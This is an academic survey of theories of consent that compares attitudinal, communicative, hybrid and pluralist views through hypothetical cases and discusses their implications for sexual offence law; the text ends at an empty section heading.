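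Manson's treatment of an unread note makes his position harder to defend. A motorcycle's owner leaves her friend a note saying that he can ride it. The friend never sees the note but takes the motorcycle anyway. Manson holds that the friend is to blame but does not wrong the owner, because she consented when she left the note. Her permission therefore takes effect without the recognition she was aiming for. An attitudinalist will ask why she has to aim for it. Manson answers that consent, like an order or a promise, is an act directed at another person. Anyone who thinks that the father at the security camera consents will deny this.

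### An attempt, public evidence or uptake

Tadros distinguished several requirements that earlier writers had tended to conflate, and Dougherty sets them out in Tadros's terms. If an attempt is enough, Ann only has to try to communicate with Ben. If consent requires public evidence, she must do something public that gives Ben sufficient evidence that she intends to release him. If it requires uptake, she must try to communicate and Ben must realise that she is consenting.

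An email can meet some of these requirements but not others. Ben asks Ann on Monday whether he can have the car on Wednesday. On Tuesday she emails him to say yes, but his spam filter catches the message. He takes the car on Wednesday anyway.

| What happens to Ann's email | An attempt is enough | Public evidence is necessary | Uptake is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben reads it before taking the car | Consent | Consent | Consent |
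| Ben finds it in his spam folder on Thursday | Consent | Unclear | Too late, or backdated consent |
| The filter deletes it and Ben never sees it | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Ann drafts it but does not send it | No consent | No consent | No consent |

An attitudinalist would find consent in all four rows, provided Ann has made up her mind. The public-evidence view gives no clear answer about the spam folder, because the evidence is somewhere Ben could have looked but didn't. The answer depends on how far Ann may expect him to check.

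Tadros argues against requiring uptake with a case in which Ben's counterpart reads an email a day late. He finds it more plausible that the sender consented on Tuesday and the recipient learned of it on Thursday. Dougherty answers with Hallie Liberto's account of a similar problem about promises. Bertha posts a letter promising Adam that she will be monogamous, then sleeps with a former partner before it arrives. Liberto thinks Bertha has broken an obligation to Adam. On her account, Bertha's promise can bind from the time she sends it, provided that Adam eventually understands it. If Bertha had intercepted the letter, she would have had no obligation.

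By the same reasoning, if Ben reads the email on Thursday, that could make it true that he was permitted to take the car on Wednesday. A defender of uptake can therefore account for late messages, but must accept that on Wednesday nobody can be sure whether Ben is wronging Ann, because that depends on whether he later opens the folder. Liberto accepts a similar uncertainty about promises.

Backdating does not help with the deleted email. Dougherty accepts Tadros's objection, which Renzo shares, that requiring uptake gives Ann less control. Following Wertheimer, he distinguishes the ability to make sure that one is consenting from the ability to make sure that one is not. Requiring uptake limits only the first, since Ann still has to attempt to consent and so cannot do it by accident. Dougherty suspects that people can usually get through with a little more effort, for instance by telephoning,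 so the loss may be small. He admits that he cannot say how much a theory of consent should depend on what usually happens.

Tadros also describes a case in which a man asks to borrow a shirt and the owner mumbles something. The man seems right to wonder whether the owner has consented. If consent required uptake, he would already know that he had no consent, because he did not understand the owner. Dougherty replies that the man may be wondering only whether the owner *tried* to consent. People who already think consent requires uptake will describe the case this way, so the case is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

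Another of Tadros's cases counts against requiring either uptake or public evidence for consent. Brenda agrees to sex with Ahmed in a language she wrongly thinks he understands. He does not realise that she has agreed, and they do not have sex. Tadros finds it very counterintuitive to say that she has not consented, and he thinks both of them have a strong interest in her having done so. Dougherty doubts that they would care much about an unused permission, when they can value the fact that she wanted to and tried. He adds that a permission does not exist merely because it would be valuable.

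When little is at stake, Dougherty does not require consent to be communicated. Public behaviour that expresses the decision is enough, even if the recipient has no evidence of it. In the case of Pool Party, Jane wants Jim at her party and asks Ken to invite him, but Ken tells Jim that he is not welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Alexander and colleagues present this as a counterexample to Dougherty's view. Dougherty finds it an odd choice, because Jane's request to Ken was public behaviour that expressed her decision. The case is a problem only for stricter accounts that would not count her request as consent.

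### Willing people who have not signalled

Most of these disagreements concern whether someone was wronged, but criminal courts also have to decide how culpable a defendant is. Alexander and colleagues argue that Dougherty's view gives the wrong answer when a person is willing but has not signalled it. In their case, Wanted Sex, a woman wants a man to have sex with her but hides this for fear of putting him off a relationship. She gives him no encouragement and resists with some force at each step. He continues, and she is pleased that he did. They hold that he did not wrong her, but that he acted culpably if he believed there was a significant risk that she was not consenting. In that case, a court might convict him of an attempt.

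Alexander and colleagues compare the man in Wanted Sex with a man who has sex with a woman knowing that she is unwilling and has not indicated otherwise. Suppose the man in Wanted Sex correctly believed that the woman was willing. If consent requires communication, both men knowingly had sex without consent. Alexander and colleagues conclude that Dougherty must regard the two men as equally culpable, which they consider a serious problem.

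Dougherty thinks that the woman's resistance weakens their argument, since some people would want the law to punish a man who ignored it. He offers them a better case, which he calls Omission. Two sexually inexperienced people are each willing to have sex if the other is, and each has given up any complaint about it, but both are too shy to show it. The man assumes that the woman would expressly refuse if she were unwilling, and they have sex. Dougherty accepts that on his view the sex is not consensual, because her silence is too ambiguous to count as consent. Even so, it would be hard to treat this man like one who knows the woman is unwilling.

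Dougherty replies that an act is either permissible or not, but that impermissible acts can be more or less bad. Stealing a pear and murdering someone are both impermissible, but murder is far worse. He likewise regards sex without a person's consent as much worse when it is also against her will. Both men are culpable, but the man in Omission is culpable for a lesser wrong.

Smith adds that culpability comes in degrees, and that American law distinguishes acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. But both men know that the woman has not signalled consent, so they differ in culpability only if their beliefs about her willingness matter. Smith's reply therefore also depends on treating her unwillingness as morally important in its own right.

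Dougherty sees two ways for the law to reflect the difference, and he does not choose between them. It could punish only sex against a person's will and leave cases like Omission to morality, as it usually does with broken promises. Or it could create two offences, with a heavier penalty for sex without willingness than for sex without a signal. A tentative draft from the American Law Institute, which writes model statutes, took a similar approach by including a misdemeanour for sex without agreement communicated by words or actions. In 2016 the Institute's council dropped the misdemeanour and defined consent as willingness to engage in the specific act.

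This reply answers the charge of equal culpability, but it is a concession to attitudinalists. If the worst sexual offences are those against a person's will, the lack of a signal cannot be what makes them so serious. Ferzan had made a similar point using the example of a man who uses a neighbour's pool without asking, unaware that she is willing to let him. He is disrespectful, but Ferzan doubts that this kind of disrespect is the main wrong in rape. Dougherty can agree and still hold that going ahead without a signal is a wrong.

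McJunkin (2026) suggests a further requirement: rape law should treat consent as a matter of proximate causation. A proximate cause is one connected closely enough to a result for the law to count it. In Wanted Sex, if the man would have continued whether or not the woman was willing, her willingness did not bring the sex about. On this approach, her willingness would not be enough for consent, even if the law required no signal.

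Dougherty notes that university campaigns may combine the slogans "consent is affirmative consent" and "sex without consent is rape", which together imply that the shy man in Omission committed rape. Anyone who accepts both slogans but reserves "rape" for sex against a person's will must be using "consent" in two senses, to mean outward agreement in the first slogan and willingness in the second. Dougherty thinks that the criminal law needs the idea of willingness to define its gravest offences. He still holds that the man in Omission acted impermissibly, since an act can be impermissible but only slightly wrong.

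## Whether a signal is enough without the attitude

Unlike the shy couple in Omission, who were willing but gave no signal, Manson's motorcycle owner said yes to her boss without meaning it. Bolinger argues that in such cases the signal is ordinarily enough for consent, even if the person intended neither to consent nor to communicate anything.

If Ben asks to borrow Ann's car and she says "yes" only to keep the peace, she has still decided to let him take it, so she consents on Alexander's account as well. She signals without assenting only if she hasn't decided this, perhaps because she is lying, isn't paying attention or doesn't realise what her words or gestures mean to others.

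### The surgeon's gamble

According to Bolinger, the power to consent serves both to give people control over their rights, as attitudinalists say, and to let them assure others that they have used that control. For example, a patient who wants an operation needs a surgeon who will perform it, and a conscientious surgeon will want to know that she is not violating the patient's rights.

Bolinger imagines a world without consent, in which an operation is permissible if the patient stably and autonomously desires it and violates his rights if he does not. Arnold asks Beth for an operation that he does not strictly need but that would probably improve his life. Beth would like to help, but she cares more about not violating anyone's rights. Arnold may be insincere, or he may discover partway through that he never really wanted the operation. In either case, Beth will have seriously wronged him,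 and other people may make her compensate him. His assurances make this less likely but cannot rule it out. Since she wrongs nobody by declining, she might reasonably decline, leaving Arnold without a surgeon.

With consent, Arnold can take the risk on himself. If he consents and turns out to have misjudged his own wishes, Beth has not wronged him and owes him nothing. From here the argument runs:

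1. Consent exists partly so that people can free others from the risk of wronging them.
2. Nobody can observe another person's attitude, and Arnold could sign a form or ask for the operation without having the attitude.
3. So if the attitude is necessary, Beth still gambles when she relies on Arnold's apparent consent.
4. A power that left her with this gamble would fail at part of what justifies it.
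5. So the attitude is not necessary, and communicative behaviour must ordinarily be enough.

The argument also applies to most communicative accounts. Manson's, for example, requires an intention to be recognised, and Beth cannot observe Arnold's intentions, just as she cannot observe his decisions.

Attitudinalists would excuse Beth for an honest mistake, but Bolinger answers that an excuse doesn't help someone who is still deciding what to do. Arnold's consent gives Beth a reason to regard the operation as permissible, whereas the prospect of being excused does not.

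But the imaginary world makes attitudinalism look riskier than it is, because attitudinalists do not equate consent with desire. People often misjudge what they want but seldom whether they have decided to allow something. If consent is a decision, Arnold can regret the operation halfway through and still have consented to it. Beth's main risk is then that he was lying or not paying attention, which is much less likely than his having misjudged what he wanted.

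No account removes all of Beth's risk. A relative may have threatened Arnold, or he may have misunderstood what she told him, and either could make his consent invalid without her knowing. Bolinger sets such defects aside to concentrate on what consent is. But an attitudinalist may reply that if surgeons can accept those risks, they can also accept a small risk of insincerity. The best answer is that Arnold can easily prevent this risk by saying "yes" only if he means it, so it is fair for him to bear it. Bolinger's argument better supports a view about who should bear the risk than the claim that consent must eliminate it.

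### Two ways of consenting

An insincere promise still binds the person who makes it, because otherwise nobody could safely rely on promises. Bolinger thinks that consent works in the same way and defines it in two parts:

- A consents to B's doing X if A either (i) satisfies the core analysis of consent or (ii) communicates that she has done so and does not cancel this communication.
- B receives a permission just if either (i) A satisfies the core analysis or (ii) A communicates that she consents, she does not cancel this, and B's best available evidence does not undermine it.

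The "core analysis" is a placeholder for whichever account best describes sincere, intentional consent. An attitudinalist can fill it with a decision to waive one's objection, in which case Ann's silent decision at breakfast still releases Ben. Manson's account implies that it does not. Bolinger does not choose between these accounts, but claims that clause (ii) gives Ben a permission even when Ann does not satisfy the core analysis, unless he has good evidence that she is lying or confused.

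On Bolinger's account, a person can communicate consent without intending to communicate anything. The account relies on a theory of signals from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A behaviour signals that something is true if a person who observes the behaviour should become more confident of it, and the signal is stronger the more her confidence should rise. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that Ann would lend her car this weekend, but people who explicitly offer their cars mean it 99 times out of 100. Then Ann's explicit offer is a strong signal that she would lend her car, whatever she is thinking when she makes it.

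A behaviour comes to signal consent, or anything else, when it regularly accompanies what it signals and people who act on it rarely run into trouble. In parts of the American Midwest, a siren at eleven on a Tuesday morning means a test of the tornado alarm, and at any other time it means a tornado. It would still mean a tornado at those other times even if someone had set it off by accident. An announcement that it is only a test cancels the usual meaning, and a remark or the circumstances can cancel a consent signal in the same way. A signal becomes weaker if people send it falsely too often.

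Raising someone's confidence is not enough to create a permission, however. Bolinger adds two conditions that a behaviour must meet before it can communicate consent:

- Publicity: It is public knowledge in the community that the behaviour communicates consent to the act in question. This means that most members know it and reasonably expect the others to know it, although a few may not.
- Burdens: Every member of the community can generally avoid the behaviour without undue cost.

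A person is responsible for a signal only if others could expect her to know what it meant and she could easily have avoided it. These two conditions are meant to keep consent under her control. How easily she could have avoided the behaviour depends on what she would have to give up, over her whole life, to avoid it whenever she does not consent. Wearing a short skirt therefore cannot communicate consent to sex, even if some people infer it, because a woman would have to stop wearing short skirts whenever she did not want sex.

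### The flatmate and the unsigned form

In Bolinger's example of accidental consent, a car owner tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow the car for the weekend and says where the key is. She isn't really thinking about it and doesn't mean to give permission, but the flatmate uses the car while she is away. Bolinger holds that the owner cannot complain that the flatmate violated her rights. Everyone knows what such words communicate, and she could easily have avoided saying them. The flatmate has to take care to respect the owner's wishes, but the owner also has to avoid making what looks exactly like a real offer.

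An attitudinalist who says nothing more about misleading behaviour would have to accept the implausible conclusion that the flatmate violated her rights, though blamelessly, and might owe her something for using the car.

In the second case, a nurse hands a doctor a consent form bearing a patient's signature and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed the form nor agrees to the surgery. The doctor's evidence is excellent, perhaps better than the flatmate's. Bolinger still holds that the doctor, though blameless, wrongs the patient by operating and owes him compensation.

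Bolinger calls the flatmate's mistake a reasonable error and the doctor's a merely rational one. An error is reasonable if the other person induced it by behaviour that meets the two conditions. It is merely rational if the evidence justified the belief but the other person did nothing of that kind. Ben makes a merely rational error when Ann's truthful brother wrongly tells him that she has agreed. Most people would call the doctor's belief reasonable too, but Bolinger's distinction depends on where the evidence came from, not how good it was. Bolinger compares merely rational errors to losing a sensible bet, since a gambler must still pay even if the odds were on his side.

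This is a plausible way to divide the burden between two innocent people, since the patient did nothing to bring about the operation. But it means that a surgeon who relies on paperwork still takes a risk. Beth can protect herself by asking Arnold directly, whereas on a strict attitudinal account she would be at risk of acting without his consent even after he answered.

### When more is at stake

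Bolinger justifies accidental consent by its usefulness in managing risk, so she wants it to be very hard to consent by accident where a mistake would be grave. A recipient has to act in good faith. If it would be irrational, given the evidence and what is at stake for both people, to assume that the other person means to consent, the recipient must look for more evidence or assume that there is no consent. Friendliness and apparent flirting are weak signs that someone would agree to intimacy, and nobody may rely on them, because a mistake would mostly harm the person who was misread and it is easy to ask. On Bolinger's main version, a recipient who ignores this requirement gets no permission. She also mentions a milder version, on which the recipient does get permission but is to blame for not checking.

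How easy a signal must be to avoid depends on the act. Quick, informal signals are useful for permitting someone to use a car, and people can usually correct a mistake. They often can't with surgery or sex, so only behaviour that is very easy to avoid can count as a signal of consent to these. Surgery and sex also tend to involve a longer exchange, which gives someone who notices a misunderstanding a chance to stop. Bolinger therefore thinks it quite unlikely that anyone would consent to either by accident.

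How widely people must understand a signal depends on who has to act on it. Two people can agree on their own signals, as when partners who practise bondage or sadomasochism decide that a safe word will end the encounter but "no" and "stop" will not. A court cannot be expected to know about such an agreement without evidence, although some partners write theirs down. Bolinger concludes that fewer signals can count in law than between friends, and that the legal default should be no permission when there is not adequate public evidence. A person could then have a moral permission that a court ought not to recognise.

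A signal given under threat does not give consent, for two reasons. If a man threatens a woman until she nods, he knows that her nod is poor evidence of what she wants, and he has made the harm she would face for not nodding too great. The same holds if he has so much power over her that she would suffer badly for refusing him. Bolinger accepts that in some such relationships a person may be unable to communicate consent at all.

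### Losing a right by accident

Many people will object that behaviour cannot change a person's rights unless she means it to, even if others reasonably interpret it as consent. Bolinger finds versions of this objection in Hurd and in the philosopher David Archard. She replies that accidental consent still depends on a person's agency, because people are responsible for knowing what their behaviour communicates and for avoiding signals they don't intend. This reply works well for the car's owner, who was careless with words she understood.

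It works less well for Adele, who wanders into a silent auction and raises her hand without knowing that this counts as a bid there. Bolinger holds that the auctioneer may record a bid unless he can tell that Adele does not know the convention. A newcomer should learn the local practice, make her ignorance clear or stay away, and otherwise accept the consequences. If her ignorance were enough to cancel the bid, the auctioneer could never rely on a raised hand.

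But Adele cannot announce that she is ignorant of a convention she has never suspected, so it is unfair to call her careless. She is held to the bid almost entirely because other people benefit from reliable signals. That may be reason enough when she stands to lose only money. It would be a poor reason to say she had permitted someone to touch her, so the view depends heavily on its stricter rules for high stakes. Bolinger also concedes that strangers who admit their ignorance may attract exploitation or hostility. She thinks that a minority group with its own practices can claim some accommodation from its neighbours, but that exempting every individual newcomer would make the signals useless.

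A related worry is that vulnerable people will be harmed when others misread them. In some societies, men may treat a woman's "no" as an invitation to persuade her and take anything short of forceful resistance as agreement. Douglas Husak and George Thomas argued in 1992, partly from survey data, that men who rely on such a convention could be blameless if it were common enough. Since signals get their meaning from patterns of behaviour, Bolinger's account might seem to imply that a woman consents whenever her behaviour counts as agreement under this convention.

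The Burdens condition prevents that. Forceful resistance is difficult and often dangerous, so avoiding the supposed signal would place an unreasonable burden on a woman, and being able to consent to sex by default is not valuable enough to justify it. A man raised with the convention may not be to blame for believing in it, but he still wrongs the woman and owes her compensation. Bolinger argues that this is fair because otherwise she would bear all the harm of the violation, and women in that society would be less secure than men merely because men were prone to this mistake. Holding him responsible also gives him and others a reason to notice that the signal is a bad one. Bolinger is discussing compensation here, not criminal punishment.

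This protects vulnerable people better than a rule that simply excuses every sincere mistake. But it also means that recipients cannot always tell from a familiar signal what they are permitted to do, because they have to judge whether other people could fairly avoid giving it. The man in the example takes a moral risk without knowing it. In Bolinger's defence, the man could learn what burdens resistance places on women by asking them or thinking about it, but he could not learn of a decision that a woman kept to herself.

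Keiser holds that in some contexts a signal without the attitude creates no permission, and uses unwanted sex as the main example of wronging someone by acting against her will. If this is right, a "yes" that the person could easily have avoided giving may not be enough when the harm comes from the act being unwanted.

### Permission without consent

Joel Feinberg argued before Bolinger, in *Harm to Self* (1986), that unexpressed attitudes cannot decide whether a recipient has permission. But he presented his conclusions as claims about the recipient's responsibility, which readers can easily take to mean whether the recipient is to blame. Bolinger thinks that his view, read as an account of consent, is very close to her own. On this account, the person who communicates consent takes over responsibility for the act and so shields the recipient from risk. Feinberg did not specify which behaviours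 could do this, but Bolinger tries to with her two conditions.

Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer developed a similar idea for medical research in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011). The standard view in bioethics is that consent is valid when it represents the patient's or volunteer's autonomous authorisation. Miller and Wertheimer object that this is unfair to investigators, because it denies them fair notice of when they may rely on a volunteer's consent and threatens the reasonable limits on their responsibility for making sure the volunteer understands the study. As Bolinger summarises their alternative, an investigator may go ahead if he has treated the volunteer fairly and responds reasonably to what he reasonably believes is an expression of consent. This would presumably allow him to enrol someone who signed the form after a careful explanation but had privately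 misunderstood part of it.

This model may differ from Bolinger's in the case of the unsigned form. The doctor reasonably believes that the signature is the patient's, and she may have treated him fairly in every other way. If that is enough, she has permission to operate on someone who has done nothing to give it. Miller and Wertheimer could avoid this result by saying that fair treatment includes checking with the patient, but a doctor might check and still be deceived by an impostor. Bolinger's account more clearly rules out permission here, because it requires the signal to come from the patient.

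They also disagree about what to call the result. Wertheimer held that consent requires an intention, but that a valid "consent transaction", which creates the permission, does not. Bolinger objects that people could then receive consent-based permissions without anyone consenting. She prefers to speak of one power and two ways of exercising it. The disagreement is partly about wording, since both views allow the flatmate to take the car. But if "consent" means whatever cancels the duty, as it does in most of this debate, Bolinger's usage is more natural.

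### Forfeiting the claim by misleading

On Renzo's view, people who deliberately mislead others forfeit their claims, so the motorcycle owner's boss did nothing wrong even though the owner never consented. An attacker similarly forfeits his right not to have his victim use force against him. Ferzan (2017), in *The Bluff*, extends this to attackers who are only pretending and then to insincere acts in general. On her view, culpably causing another person to believe that one has exercised a normative power has the same effect as exercising it, so "insincere consent counts as consent".

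Ferzan quotes an 1862 New Jersey decision about a father who let his son have some household furniture without telling him that it was not a gift. The court said the father should not be able to keep the furniture from his son's creditors by later revealing his "secret intentions". A gift normally requires an intention to give, but the father had let his son present the furniture in good faith as his own.

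Renzo defends forfeiture by arguing that nobody should have the power to turn others into wrongdoers by lying to them. Attitudinalists who add such a rule agree with Bolinger about liars and the unsigned form, but not always about people who innocently mislead others.

| Case | Bolinger | Attitudinalism with Ferzan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The motorcycle owner lies to her boss | Permission, if she could easily have refused | Permission |
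| The car's owner speaks without thinking | Permission | Permission only if she was culpable |
| Adele bids without knowing it | Permission | No permission |
| The patient never signed the form | No permission | No permission |

Ferzan's rule covers reckless misleading as well as lying, so it would apply to the car's owner if she realised that the flatmate might take her seriously and didn't care. If the thought never crossed her mind, she is less clearly culpable. Renzo suggests that forfeiture may also cover some unintended cases but does not say which. Extending it to every careless speaker would bring attitudinalism very close to Bolinger's view in practice, though it seems harsh to say that someone forfeits a right through a moment's inattention. If the mix-up with the form was a trick by the nurse, the patient keeps their rights under Ferzan's rule, because only the person who does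 the tricking is answerable for it.

Ferzan argues that sincere and insincere acts change rights for different reasons, and that theorists who regard consent as a speech act also need to explain why insincerity does not cancel it. Bolinger argues that both change rights because people need a dependable way to permit things. Her account is simpler, but Ferzan's better explains the thought that a liar has only herself to blame.

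Culpability is often as hard to observe as assent, which is a problem for the forfeiture account. Ferzan cites a 2009 federal case in South Carolina in which a college senior pursued her psychology professor and began a sexual relationship with him. She later sued for harassment, saying she had continued it only because she feared for her grade. She agreed that she had pretended to welcome the relationship and that he had never suggested her grade was at risk. Ferzan notes that she may not have been culpable, given his position. If she was not, she forfeited nothing, and the professor could not have known this from her behaviour. On Bolinger's account, whether her signal was enough depends instead on how much a student stood to lose if she stopped showing that she was willing, and a professor can consider that before he relies on the signal.

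## Accounts that require both, or keep both apart

Hybrid theorists hold that consent requires both internal assent and a signal of it. On their account, Ben may take Ann's car only if she has decided to let him and has shown it. Bolinger, by contrast, allows a signal to create a permission without internal assent, and attitudinalists allow assent to create one without a signal.

The two conditions must also be connected. Suppose Ann has privately decided that Ben may have the car, and when he asks for it, she is nodding along to the radio. She has assented, and her nod would ordinarily communicate consent, but it has nothing to do with her decision. The legal theorist Emily Sherwin's version of the hybrid account avoids this problem. As Anderson (2022) describes it in *A Phenomenological Approach to Sexual Consent*, consent is both a subjective decision and a social act that expresses that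 decision.

### What requiring both achieves

The hybrid account is attractive because it seems to protect both people. Ann cannot lose her claim through words she did not mean, as the motorcycle owner does on a communicative account. And as long as she has given no signal, Ben knows he still has his duty, because a decision she keeps to herself cannot end it. The law of abandonment likewise requires both an intention to give up the property and an act that shows it.

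But Ben gets only part of the protection he might want. He knows that he has no permission if Ann has given no signal, but if she has given one, his permission still depends on whether she meant it, which he cannot tell. Bolinger's surgeon, Beth, would therefore still risk operating without permission after Arnold had signed the form. A hybrid theorist could add Ferzan's forfeiture rule, but this would not protect Beth if Arnold misled her innocently.

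The account also has trouble with willing people who give no signal. It implies that the father at the security camera cannot release his son and that the shy couple in Omission have sex without consent. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* mentions a similar case used by attitudinalists, in which a person willingly takes part in sex but speaks the language badly and accidentally uses words that suggest refusal. If consent requires a signal that others would recognise, this person has not consented. A hybrid theorist could require only an attempt to communicate, but then a recipient who has seen no signal could not tell whether he has consent.

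So the hybrid account inherits a problem from each side. Its defenders can reply that one mistake is worse than the other. An account that is too strict implies that some people are wronged by acts they were happy to allow, while one that is too lenient implies that people have lost rights over their own bodies that they meant to keep. This is a reason to be strict about surgery and sex, but it is a weak one for cars and pens, and it doesn't help the father.

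### Whether hybrids are communicative accounts already

Schnüriger doubts that most hybrid accounts are a separate position. He compares consent with what the philosopher J. L. Austin called performative speech acts, in which a person makes something the case by saying it, as when someone christens a ship or gives an order. Whether a person is performing such an act can depend on what is in her mind. *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* gives the example of someone who signs a contract in a language he doesn't understand. He makes the usual marks but arguably does not agree to anything. If performing the act already requires the right intention, there is little point in adding a mental condition and calling the result a hybrid.

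This criticism applies to many accounts called hybrid. Keiser notes that their defenders commonly describe consent as an intentional action. Manson, who rejects hybrid accounts, also requires an intention.

But it does not apply to an account that requires internal assent. The motorcycle owner performs the act intentionally but hasn't given up her objection. A performative theorist can say that she consented insincerely, as people sometimes promise insincerely, but a hybrid theorist who requires assent has to say that she did not consent. The hybrid theorist then needs to explain why insincerity prevents consenting but not promising.

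It is not always clear which kind of hybrid an author has in mind. Alexander and colleagues take Dougherty to require both an attitude and its communication. Dougherty himself defines the behavioural view more loosely, to include both a version where the behaviour could be enough by itself and one where it has to accompany an attitude, such as a decision to give consent.

### Two ways of wronging someone

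Keiser accepts that attitudes and behaviour both matter, but denies that they combine into a single thing called consent. She starts from what she calls consent's normative role. Whatever plays this role comes from the consent-giver's own agency, concerns a particular act, and releases the recipient from a duty owed to her. Most theorists assume that only one thing can play it. Keiser's pluralism is the view that attitudes and behaviour each can, for different reasons. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

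1. For at least some acts, B wrongs A by doing the act if A does not have a certain attitude towards it.
2. B also wrongs A by running an unjustified risk of wronging her in this way, even if she turns out to have the attitude.
3. A's attitude ensures that B does not wrong her in the way described in premise 1.
4. A's behaviour can ensure that B does not wrong her in the way described in premise 2, because it can give him good enough evidence of her attitude.
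5. So attitudes and behaviour can each release B from a duty to A, and each can be present while the other is missing.

Her example for premise 1 is unwanted sex. For premise 2, she points out that it is wrong to fire at random into a crowd even if the bullets miss everyone. Attitudinalists usually say that someone who takes such a risk and gets lucky is culpable but has wronged nobody. Keiser replies that a person can be merely culpable with respect to one wrong and guilty of another, as someone who tries and fails to kill is guilty of attempted murder.

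An attitudinalist might concede that running the risk is wrong but deny that it wrongs the person at risk. Keiser answers with an example in which someone aims a partly loaded gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger, without knowing which chamber holds the bullet. Even if the gun does not go off, the target can blame the shooter and hold her to account. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, Keiser treats this as a sign that the shooter violated a duty owed to the target.

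A communicationist might instead reject premise 1. If what B may do depends only on his beliefs or his evidence, then he does not wrong A by going ahead when everything suggests that she is willing. Keiser objects that if it depends on his beliefs, prejudice or wishful thinking could make unwanted sex permissible. If it depends on the evidence he already has, he has no duty to look for more, although people plainly should check before they risk violating someone's body. In either case, A no longer settles what he may do and can only try to influence his beliefs or his evidence.

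What a person needs before going ahead depends on the context. Two near-strangers on a date do not know each other well enough to judge what the other is willing to do, so they have to rely on each other's behaviour. If one initiates sex when nothing in the other's behaviour shows that she is willing, he wrongs her even if she is in fact willing.

Mona and Lisa, by contrast, are long-term partners who trust each other. Lisa sleeps through her alarm one morning, and Mona wakes her with a kiss. Lisa has given no signal, but she has the right attitude, and their history gives Mona enough evidence of it. Keiser concludes that Mona does not wrong Lisa. She suggests that anyone who doubts that a sleeping person can have such an attitude imagine that Lisa is only pretending to be asleep. She also rejects the idea that Lisa had signalled her consent by her behaviour on earlier mornings, because people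 do not agree to all future sexual contact by agreeing to it once.

She uses this case against the hybrid account, which requires a signal in every context and so implies that Mona wronged Lisa. She also objects that the account hides how consent works. In her view, the attitude and the signal each remove a separate objection to the act, and together they create no new moral reason. The recipient may wrong the person twice if both are missing and once if only one is. A hybrid theorist describes the situation simply as a lack of consent, whether the attitude, the signal or both are missing.

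A weakness of Keiser's argument is that, on her account, behaviour matters only as evidence. Ann's truthful brother or Renzo's waiver detector could give Ben equally good evidence that Ann is willing to lend the car. That evidence would make it reasonable for Ben to go ahead, but it would not be Ann's consent. An attitudinalist can therefore accept that both kinds of wrong exist and hold that only the first concerns consent, while the second is a form of recklessness.

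Keiser thinks this reply begs the question, since people use the word "consent" for both the decision and the "yes", and both fit the normative role. Ann's "yes" does come from her agency, unlike her brother's report. But her decision and her "yes" don't seem to fit the role equally well if the effect of the "yes" depends on how much Ben can learn from it.

In practice, Keiser's view is close to the hybrid account for near-strangers and to attitudinalism for Mona and Lisa. She is less sure whether a signal can ever create a permission without the attitude. If acting against someone's attitude would wrong her, it still wrongs her when she says "yes", although her partner may be blameless if he had every reason to believe her. Keiser therefore thinks Bolinger's account makes permission too easy to acquire.

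### Full and defective consent

Renzo looks at what the recipient of consent does. In his case of the estranged son, the father's waiver means that the son commits no theft, but something has still gone wrong. People normally use consent to guide what others do to them, whereas this father has adjusted his will to what his son was going to do anyway.

Renzo finds the same fault in an order. In his example, a battalion is so enraged by the sight of the enemy that it is about to charge without waiting for a command. The general sees this and quickly orders the attack to save face. His order is binding, and a soldier who stayed behind would be disobeying it, but it has not guided anyone.

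On Renzo's account, ideal or full consent has three requirements:

- The consent-giver has formed the relevant mental state, which he takes to be a waiver of her claim.
- There are signs that she has done so.
- The recipient is tracking her mental state by responding to those signs.

A sign of consent doesn't have to be an attempt to communicate, but the recipient has to respond to what the consenter has decided on this occasion and cannot rely on what she would usually decide.

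If the consenter has formed the mental state but the recipient is not responding to any sign of it, her consent is defective. It still cancels his duty, so she has no claim against him. But it leaves what Renzo calls a moral remainder, which may be a duty to apologise, make amends, pay compensation or simply explain.

He does not owe this duty to her, even if she would benefit from it. Renzo compares it with promising someone that you will give their partner a massage. The partner gets the massage, but only the person you promised has a claim to it. Similarly, the son may have a duty to return the money, but his father cannot demand it. A person who forgives an unrepentant wrongdoer also gives up her claims against him, yet he still ought to apologise.

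Suppose Ann silently decides to lend Ben her car, and he takes it without knowing she has decided this. On the hybrid account, he has violated her right and she may be entitled to compensation. On Renzo's account, he has not violated her right. He ought at least to apologise, though she has no right to an apology.

Attitudinalists can explain the apology more simply, since they hold that Ben acted culpably. Renzo answers by changing the son's case so that the son needs the money to prevent a moral tragedy and is not culpable for taking it. The son still ought at least to explain himself, and Renzo thinks only the defect in his permission accounts for this.

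But Dougherty has proposed another explanation, a duty of due diligence, which is a secondary duty to check that one is complying with one's primary duty not to act without consent. An emergency might justify the son in not checking with his father but still leave him with something to explain. An attitudinalist who accepts this duty can therefore say much of what Renzo says about the case. They would still disagree, partly about how the duties are structured, because Renzo thinks that responding to the consent-giver's decision is part of the primary duty itself.

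Renzo denies that he is merely combining the two older views. He still treats communication only as evidence of a mental state, and his additional requirement concerns the recipient, not the consent-giver. He compares his view with externalism about knowledge, which holds that a person's belief can be justified partly by facts outside her mind.

The case of Mona and Lisa is a problem for Renzo's account. If Lisa shows no sign of her attitude that morning, Mona is relying on their history, and on his account Lisa's consent seems defective. Yet it would be odd to think that Mona owed an apology or even an explanation for the kiss. Renzo could reply that the remainder may be very small, but then the difference between full and defective consent hardly matters in such cases.

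### An offence for each missing element

Dougherty's idea of two sexual offences resembles Keiser's two wrongs. The graver offence would be sex without willingness, and the lesser would be sex without a signal. Dougherty suggests that a statute could define both "mental consent", a person's willingness to engage in a specific sexual act, and "behavioural consent", her positive agreement, communicated by words or actions.

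The two offences are meant to make punishment proportionate to how wrong an act is. Dougherty adds that a single offence with different penalties might do just as well. Either arrangement would answer Alexander and colleagues' charge of equal culpability, which rests on the assumption that he would write a single hybrid definition into the law.

The definitions do not settle what should happen to someone who relies on a convincing "yes" from an unwilling person. He has sex without her mental consent, which is the conduct the graver offence prohibits, but he may have had no way of knowing that she was unwilling. A legislature would also have to decide what a defendant must have known, or should have known, to be convicted.

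A person can support separate offences without accepting Keiser's view of what consent is. Keiser notes that Dougherty argued for separate offences in 2018 without taking a position on what consent is. An attitudinalist, for instance, could regard the lesser offence as a penalty for taking risks with other people.

### Whether permission is the right model for sex

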